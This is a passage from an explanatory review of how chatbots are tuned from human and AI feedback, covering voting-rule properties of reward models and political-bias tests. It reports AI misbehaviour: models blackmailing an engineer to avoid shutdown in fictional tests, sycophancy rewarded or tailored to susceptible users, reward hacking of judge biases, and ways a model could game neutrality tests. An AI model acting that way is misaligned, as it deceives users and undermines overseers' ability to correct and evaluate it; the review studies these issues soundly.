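To keep such weights out of the reward, Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints. Desirable behaviors could have only zero or positive weights, and undesirable ones only zero or negative weights. The rankings still determined the size of each weight, but not its sign. For Gemma, the constraint removes the direct reward for sycophancy, though it may leave a weight of zero, which doesn't discourage sycophancy either. The researchers describe their results with the constrained reward as "qualitatively similar" to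 those with the unconstrained one.

The clear drop in sycophancy came from a penalty the researchers added by hand. They had models rate a poem or a mathematical solution after the user claimed to like or dislike it. As the penalty grew, the user's opinion had less effect on the ratings that all three tuned models gave. The same happened with arguments, which the training had not included. The penalty also covered contradicting the user for show, since a model could otherwise have avoided sycophancy that way. Some sycophancy remained, partly because of grading errors.

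These models learned by imitating the best-scoring answers from a fixed collection. Gaebler and colleagues leave open what would happen under reinforcement learning, which would let a model search for new answers that exploit the graders.

### Readable criteria and the judges who apply them

The best argument for written criteria is that developers can't avoid choosing principles and, as the Constitutional AI paper by Bai and colleagues puts it, can only leave them hidden or implicit. An outsider can object to a particular line in a published constitution, and the developer can change that line without collecting thousands of new ratings. Fitted weights also make priorities visible. Gemma's preference for sycophancy appeared as a single weight with the wrong sign, whereas an ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing.

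Critics can argue that writing criteria down only moves the bias to whoever writes and applies them. Bai and colleagues admitted that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group should redo them. Other researchers later tried this with principles gathered from the public. Language models now write many rubrics, so their blind spots can enter before any judging starts. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking points out that a judge model's biases pass into the reward, where the tuned model can exploit them. Mu and colleagues warn that replacing human feedback with a model's could magnify the model's biases. Whoever sets the weights on the criteria can also use them to promote a political position as easily as to reduce flattery.

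The reply is right about the bias, but that doesn't support going back to ratings, because raters are biased too. The reply does show that publishing the criteria isn't enough. Anthropic's constitution was public, but reading it would not have revealed how Gemma would apply it. Outsiders need the judge's verdicts to see that. Gaebler and colleagues released the verdicts, along with the rankings and fitted weights, but outsiders have no such record of a company's private training unless the company publishes one.

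### Teaching the reasons

Developers can teach a model why a principle matters, as well as scoring whether an answer follows it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier finding that AI models tested in fictional dilemmas sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on similar dilemmas improved their scores on the test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misbehavior on one test to about zero, even though the model faced the dilemma itself in the test and had only advised others in training. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

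Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, also reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. The newer models differed from Opus 4 in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that teaching reasons works.

Teaching reasons differs from rule-based rewards, which left the grader as little discretion as possible. A model can't satisfy a broad value by checking off items, but a judge will also find it harder to tell whether an answer follows that value.

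It is also unclear how well such lessons generalize. A model that explains a principle well may still ignore it in an unfamiliar situation, and a developer can find that out only by testing the model in that situation.

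## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

Ratings, votes and written principles all come from people, and people want different things from a chatbot. Better hiring and instructions can reduce raters' mistakes, but not real conflicts of taste or values. A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's choices is in effect combining them by a voting rule, even if nobody has thought about which one.

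### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others.

For example, 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Their comparisons give these win rates:

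| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority ranks A first and A beats each of the other two answers in pairwise comparisons. B's fitted reward is 0.53 higher than A's, which implies that B should beat A 63% of the time, but it does so 45% of the time. If the base policy gives all three answers equally often, the policy tuned at β = 5 gives B 93% of the time and A 7%.

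*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general result. The loss is lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so answers with higher actual averages must have higher rewards.

The winner in the example depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the developer compares only A and B, A wins. If C is included, B wins only if C makes up more than 10% of the answers drawn for comparison. A language model can write many paraphrases of one answer, so the winner could depend on how many paraphrases of each answer happen to be sampled. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

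Data processing can also change which answer wins. Some developers collect several ratings per pair and keep only the majority's choice. This ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, a method known as Copeland's rule, so A would win.

### Which winner serves users better

B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of raters. If a chatbot must give everybody the same answer, B looks like the fairer default. Critics of Borda count object that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones. And if the question has a correct answer and that answer is A, B's wider appeal is no reason to choose B.

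Rankings also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If the 55% of raters who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, and the rest value B at 1 and A at 0, then B's average value is about 0.95 and A's is 0.55. But if A's supporters value B at only 0.1 and the others value it at 0.2, B's average drops to about 0.15, below A's, even though the votes are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average value from comparisons alone.

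"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and mildly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help those students, but it would also give more influence to people with extreme views.

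A developer can at least detect such conflicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and tested them on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into unsafe answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the unsafe answer 25% of the time. The better of their two versions did so 13% of the time when they scored each answer by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This caution suits safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. Elsewhere, it could suppress a useful answer that one group strongly dislikes.

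### What a voting rule should guarantee

Social choice theory is the study of voting rules and other collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use it deliberately. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules pick three different winners. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so whichever option wins, most voters prefer a specific other option. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for ranking three or more options breaks at least one of a few reasonable conditions, unless it copies one voter.

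Since no rule has every desirable property, the practical question is which ones a method gives up. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, checked two properties:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should rank higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking matches the majority's choice on every pair, the method should produce that ranking.

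Bradley-Terry fitting fails the majority condition in the example above, where the majority's ranking is A, B, C. It satisfies Pareto optimality if each answer's reward can be set independently. But a real reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data, so it calculates rewards from an answer's features. Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fit can contradict a unanimous choice.

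The construction is easier to follow with invented labels. Most raters like formality and warmth equally. The rest dislike formality and don't care about warmth. The raters compare three answers with formality 2, 1 and 0 and warmth 1, 1 and 0. In each pair, the same majority prefers the more formal answer, so the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The formality scores are already evenly spaced, so warmth gets a weight of zero.

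Suppose two answers are nearly identical, except that one is slightly less formal and warmer by twice as much. Everybody prefers that one, the majority for its warmth and the minority for its informality. The reward model, which measures only formality, scores it lower. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the full proof adds near-copies like these to the training data and shows that the fitted model barely changes.

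Halpern and colleagues report that later work showed the same failure in richer families of reward models. These proofs show that the failure can happen but not how often, and people rarely agree unanimously on contested questions anyway. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for weighted sums that satisfies both conditions. They also prove that a rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can't guarantee Pareto optimality in this setting, so replacing votes with majority labels is not a complete fix.

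### How much value a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value users lose when a model learns from comparisons. It defines distortion as the best achievable average value to users divided by the average value the tuned model delivers. In its model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with value differences multiplied by a sharpness s. At s = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

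Even unlimited votes can fail to reveal the best answer. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. A's average value is 0.20, and every other answer's is 0.08. But at s = 5, the majority's many weak preferences cancel the minority's strong ones, and A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so the votes give no sign that A is best.

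Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)).

At s = 5, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get only 40% of the value they could have had. Without a KL limit, the corresponding upper bound for RLHF is the square of this figure, about 6.4. With a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with s. The Bradley-Terry fit is less accurate on pairs that raters seldom compared, and the KL limit may restrict the model to choosing between those answers.

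An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy, rather than calculating a score for each answer. When majority preferences form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy randomizes among several answers. The method is safer in the worst case but not better in every case. In the 55–45 example, it would always give A, even though 45% of raters ranked it last.

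The bounds for RLHF also apply to Chatbot Arena, which pools votes in the same way from people with very different tasks. Its top-ranked model might therefore not give users the most value on average.

Asking each person for more information would help, because one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover how preferences are distributed, under some assumptions about their structure. Ratings on a scale show the strength of preferences more directly, but people can exaggerate them more easily.

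### Raters who exaggerate

A rater who cares about the finished model may do better by lying. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. An honest rating would make the average 5. Reporting 0 instead lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 the rater wanted.

Comparisons don't prevent this. In the 55–45 example, A's supporters can falsely claim to prefer C to B. If a little more than 35% of all raters do so, B's average win rate falls below 55% and A wins. Each of these raters has lied about only one pair, and their answers on that pair alone would look like ordinary disagreement.

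Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who systematically misreport their preferences to get the result they want. In their simplest case, one rater values only feature 1 and another values only feature 2. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. But if the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, A's apparent total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's actual value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. With more raters, a single strategic rater can make the result almost worthless to the group in the worst case. A method designed to protect the worst-off rater can also be manipulated.

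A method is strategy-proof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, such a method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average value, or 2.5% for a team of 40. The result follows from a classic theorem about voting. With three or more possible winners, the only strategy-proof rule that doesn't involve chance is to obey one fixed voter, who may love an answer that is useless to everyone else.

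Their remedy is to accept a small incentive to lie. They estimate each rater's weights on the features separately and take the median weight for each feature. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, the median rating stays at 6 whether the unhappy rater reports 3 or 0. With enough comparisons per rater and enough raters, the method approaches the best average result, and raters can gain little by lying.

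This guarantee requires that a policy can vary each feature independently, which is doubtful for chatbots because, for example, shorter answers often sound more confident. A median also ignores strong minority preferences, so it would do nothing for the students who need Pell Grants. All of this is theory about what strategic raters could do. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to manipulate a model's politics, but members of the public invited to help write its rules might. Online processes also have to stop people from voting through several accounts.

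### Asking a wider public

Most raters are contractors or volunteers, but a chatbot affects many more people. Some developers have therefore looked for stakeholder criteria, which are standards set by a group with an interest in the model's answers, such as a company, a public panel or a government. Three projects have asked broader groups of people what they want.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The project drew samples of at least 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. Participants described their values, talked to chatbots about topics of their choice and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The study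 took them about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

PRISM's participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, which had an average score of 54 and a wide spread. PRISM produced a dataset rather than a retrained chatbot, so it did not measure any effect on helpfulness. Its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

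In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The two organizations used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them as a constitution, and trained a model on it. About half of the constitution's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias.

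Public input therefore didn't make the model less helpful, at least on general tests. Those tests don't measure whether it handled disputed questions as the public wanted, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose also govern everyone else.

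In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the rules and that the company made changes in response to disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80% and says participants came from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and use of AI. The changes included new guidance on political content. According to the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. Support for the rules is not evidence that the revisions made answers more helpful.

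A thousand people is enough for many purposes. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. Sample size matters less than whom the organizers leave out and who makes the final decisions. The Anthropic project asked only Americans, and in both company projects staff decided how to turn the public's views into rules, which made the panels mainly advisory. That may be necessary, because a popular proposal can be unsafe or impossible to carry out.

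### One standard, personal answers or several models

Even a better panel has to reach a single verdict if there is only one standard. A shared standard is easy to publish and debate, and it treats everyone alike. The objection is that people who disagree with it have no alternative, and strong tuning makes their position worse. In the 55–45 example, 55% of raters liked A best but would almost never see it after tuning, because the other 45% disliked it most.

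Personalization would give everyone their first choice, with A going to its supporters and B to everyone else. Fitting a separate reward model to every user would take far too much data, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few reward components from all users and estimate each user's mix from a handful of choices. The objection to personalization is that it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. It also helps a model tailor its sycophancy to particular users, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where the model singled out susceptible users.

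Offering several models falls somewhere in between. Developers could build one for each country, or collect ratings first and then group people by how they rated. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split into two parties. They also warn that it may divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that models with different goals may conflict when they interact. People within each group will disagree too, so the voting problem remains on a smaller scale.

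A single model can also give several answers in one response, for example by listing three typical views on a disputed question. This works for opinions, but it makes responses longer and is little use to someone who needs one decision.

Whether to personalize answers or apply a shared standard probably depends on who bears the consequences. Tone, language and level of detail mainly affect the user, so personalizing them does little harm. Facts call for a shared standard because they shouldn't change with the reader, and so do answers that might hurt people who never see or rate them. Political answers are harder to place because they can mix facts with values, and users may disagree about which is which.

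## Political lean in tuned models and how companies test for it

A tuned model can lean politically without anyone intending it. The lean may come from the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, or the instructions given to the raters or the model. It could also come from training the model to be truthful, if accurate statements tend to share features with statements from one side of politics. Each source calls for a different remedy. Hiring different raters, for example, won't remove a lean that was already in the text.

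### Whose answers tuned models match

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups, using a score that equals 1 for a perfect match and falls as the answers get further apart. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale, a model that always picks the next step, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

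Base models gave answers closest to those of people with moderate views and lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. This roughly fits the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had degrees, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI hadn't said who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so tuning doesn't always cause this shift.

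OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-003 matched liberals better than very conservative people, but it matched both groups less well than the base model davinci did. Davinci scored 0.77 with both groups, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. Calling the tuned models "liberal" leaves out the lower match with liberals.

The main reason seems to be that the model usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people in any group disagree. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Strong tuning can turn an ordinary majority view among raters into nearly unanimous answers.

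### A left lean from truthfulness data

Raters' opinions can't be the whole explanation, because a lean can appear when training uses no human preferences. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models only to score correct statements above incorrect ones. They used three sizes of base model and four datasets covering encyclopedia facts, science questions, common misconceptions and simple facts written by language models. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

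The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favored the left-leaning statements.

Left-leaning statements on climate change may score higher because they are more often accurate, since one side more often disputes the science. Accuracy is harder to use as an explanation for labor unions, where the left lean was strongest, or for taxes and the death penalty, where the reward models scored right-leaning statements higher. Positions on these topics depend heavily on values, which a dataset of science questions can't settle.

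Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data, but they found very little (about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and under 1% of the others), and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was style: if false statements and right-leaning ones both used more negative words, for example, a reward model could learn to penalize those words. A simple model that counted short runs of words showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, but not on the other three datasets.

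That leaves at least two possible explanations. The base models may have learned from their pretraining text that people who write accurately about science also tend to express left-leaning views. Or the test itself may be biased, since GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements and could have made one side's more plausible.

Further experiments could separate these explanations. If researchers swapped the "true" and "false" labels and retrained, a lean that depends on learning truth should flip to the right, while one that comes from the base model's general preferences should stay on the left. They could also have people on the left and right rewrite their own side's statements, then test whether the lean remains. To separate the raters' influence from that of their instructions, a developer could have Democrats and Republicans judge the same answers under two sets of instructions, then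 train a reward model on each of the four sets of ratings.

Instructions to a model can also cause a political lean without further training. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes complaints made after xAI changed Grok's system prompt to tell the model to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Users' complaints are weak evidence of how large the shift was. But changing a system prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so raters and training text would not explain a shift caused by that change.

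### xAI's instructions to raters

xAI had also written a political criterion into its ratings. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published in February 2025, drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. xAI told its raters, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its sample prompts included whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

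The stated aim was to offer an alternative to chatbots that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, considers left-leaning, according to PolitiFact. The guidance was also less one-sided than those two phrases suggest. According to CBS News, xAI's guidance for new tutors was that Grok shouldn't push a view of its own, either for or against a user's bias, or treat both sides of a debate as valid when they aren't.

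If the training text and most raters lean left, as the studies above suggest, telling raters to watch for that lean is a reasonable correction. But training doesn't stop once the model is balanced. Suppose every answer slants left or right, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Using invented numbers, say raters notice and mark down 80% of left-slanted answers but only 40% of right-slanted ones, and choose at random when they have marked down both or neither. The right-slanted answer then wins 70% of comparisons with a left-slanted one.

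If 80% of the base policy's answers slant left, tuning at β = 1 lowers that share to 63%, which is an improvement. At β = 5, about 5% slant left and 95% slant right. To avoid this overcorrection, raters would have to watch equally closely for slant in both directions, and the developer would have to keep measuring the result.

It is unclear how much the instructions changed Grok. *Grok Grok*, a commentary from early 2025, described the model as "rather woke" and extremely critical of Musk, despite the company's aim. Later that year Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI briefly took it offline. xAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the raters' influence from that of system prompts, training text or weak safeguards.

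### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their criteria for political bias and the tests based on them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, one question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and another states that the country is "being invaded".

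A GPT-5 model graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when several views are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

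Charged liberal questions caused more bias than charged conservative ones. The models may have a political asymmetry, or OpenAI may have made the liberal questions more provocative. The scores alone can't settle which, because deciding whether two questions are equally charged requires judgment.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US Claude conversations touch on politics, policy or social issues. If the same were true of ChatGPT's responses, 0.01% of the total would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That would still be low, but the estimate depends on OpenAI's own grader and definition of bias.

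Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the test's content doesn't match the company's language about objectivity. Most of the five faults do concern how the model treats the user and expresses itself, rather than whether its claims are true. A calm answer with a false statistic could avoid several of them. The faults are still worth measuring, and one of them, amplifying a user's stance, is a form of sycophancy.

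OpenAI writes that it built the evaluation to "test and train" its models but doesn't explain how it would use the scores in training. If it rewards a model for low scores on these five faults, the test is no longer an independent check. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it relied on thumbs-up clicks both to train GPT-4o and to evaluate it.

### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Anthropic tests whether a model helps opposing political sides equally well. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, for tasks such as essays, stories, jokes and analysis. In each pair, two users with opposing views make matching requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

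| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The top four even-handedness scores are too close to rank. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Anthropic tested it without a system prompt, while the Claude models had one that told them to be balanced. Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

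The choice of grader mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on whether the answers were even-handed in 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, but graders who agree can still both be wrong. When the two models disagreed, it was sometimes because GPT-5 passed a pair that Claude failed, in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

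Anthropic trains its models to be even-handed as well as testing whether they are. Since early 2024, it has rewarded models for answers that fit written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. In its post, Anthropic presents the mirrored requests as a check on this training rather than as a reward, but a high score still shows mainly that the model meets Anthropic's own definition of even-handedness.

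Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that the company claimed 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site could not find a pair count or a named grader for that claim. With scores this close to the maximum, the test may soon be unable to distinguish a better model from one that is only better suited to the test.

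### Why outside tests disagree

Tests by outsiders have produced less flattering and often contradictory results. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had ordinary users judge whether answers were slanted. Harrison (2025) reports in a Stanford article that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean in models' discussions of contentious topics. Republicans' suspicion of technology companies wouldn't explain why Democrats saw the lean too. Users also trusted many models more when the models were told to be neutral.

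In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions and classified the arguments in their answers as left-leaning or right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the rest. Even Arya, a chatbot that the platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones.

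A Swedish study from the same year reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and collected just over 148,000 texts. They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral toward a proposal, then compared the results with the positions of Sweden's parties. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

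Both studies could be right. Asking a model directly whether the government should provide health insurance encourages it to take a side, while asking for an analysis encourages it to present several views. The political center also differs by country. An argument for tax-funded healthcare counts as left-wing in the US, where the policy would replace much of the existing system, but in Sweden the same argument mostly defends the current system.

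Tests in Denmark gave a less reassuring result than those in Sweden. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that a Danish team tested a partly different set of models in February and March. Studies in Scandinavia therefore don't always find chatbots neutral.

Small changes in a question can also reverse the answer. In ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when told it was already in place, but only 34% when the same trade-off was presented as a new proposal. These models could therefore look conservative on a test that asks mainly about new left-wing programs and progressive on one that asks about cutting existing programs.

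Models differ most when they are forced to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which Convovo, a research and design studio, asked models about nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that the results didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

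The evidence on ordinary use partly supports OpenAI. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people ask their own ChatGPT accounts about the election just before the midterms. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. But the accounts' memory of past conversations moved answers slightly toward the user's own party, by about 0.10 standard deviations. This slant, which a forced-choice test would not have revealed, seemed to be in what the answers emphasized. These results are preliminary.

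These tests give very different pictures of the same two families of models:

| Test | Task | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Mirrored requests | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| *Washington Post*, June 2026 | Political questions | 80% only left-leaning | 40% only left-leaning |
| Chalmers, October 2026 | Writing about Swedish issues | Mostly neutral | Deviated on three topics |
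| Convovo, October 2026 | Naming one candidate | 97% Democrat | 92% Republican |

The model versions differ, so some of the variation may reflect real changes in the models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. But a model can also produce all of these results without changing. It could write equally good essays for both parties, favor the left when asked for its verdict, and pick Democrats when it isn't allowed to abstain.

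Scoring rules can make results look even worse when failing any one criterion counts as failing overall. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. If faults occur independently, a 60% chance of failing each of the other two criteria is enough to bring the overall failure rate to about 90%.

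### Four definitions of neutrality

The tests use different definitions of neutrality, and a model can satisfy each one without being fair. Anthropic defines a neutral model as one that treats mirrored requests equally. The easiest ways to game this definition are to give both sides equally poor help, such as two vague summaries, or to pad the weaker answer until it looks as thorough as the stronger one.

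Equal treatment conflicts with accuracy when the evidence favors one side. Suppose one user asks for research showing that human activity is warming the climate, and another asks for research showing that it isn't. An honest model can offer the first user far stronger studies. A grader that checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence would mark the pair down, and the model could raise its score by omitting good studies from the first answer or overstating weak ones in the second.

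Another definition requires each answer to present both sides. A model can meet it by adding "however" and a weak counterargument, much as models trained on rubrics learned to name an item without discussing it. In a more substantive example from the *Post*, models were asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favor, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. That answer helped Gemini look balanced, but it probably did not serve users better. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflicted with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

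Measuring perceived slant lets users, rather than experts, decide what balance looks like, but it also rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. If Democrats and Republicans each saw an answer as neutral when it leaned one point toward their own side, a model that identified its users' politics could give each group its preferred version and get a perfect score, although the two versions would be two points apart. Users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described flattering and critical chatbots as objective about equally often, so they might not notice the slant. When a model correctly reports the result of an election that some voters believe was stolen, those voters will probably see bias.

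The fourth approach is to refuse to take sides. ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate in the Princeton study, but what it emphasized still varied with the user's party. A model can also game this standard by treating any awkward question as political and declining to answer, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic both measure refusals. Declining to say whether abortion is wrong may be sensible, but a voter who asks whether a candidate's claim about unemployment is true needs an answer, even if it embarrasses one party.

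### The case for testing anyway

These tests are useful even if developers disagree about what counts as neutral. Developers can detect a shift in either direction by asking the same questions before and after an update. This comparison could have shown xAI, before users complained, how much its new system prompt changed Grok's answers. Large gaps between models are also informative. Llama 4's 66% on mirrored requests probably reflects a real problem, whatever the right score would be, although the graders disagreed most about that model.

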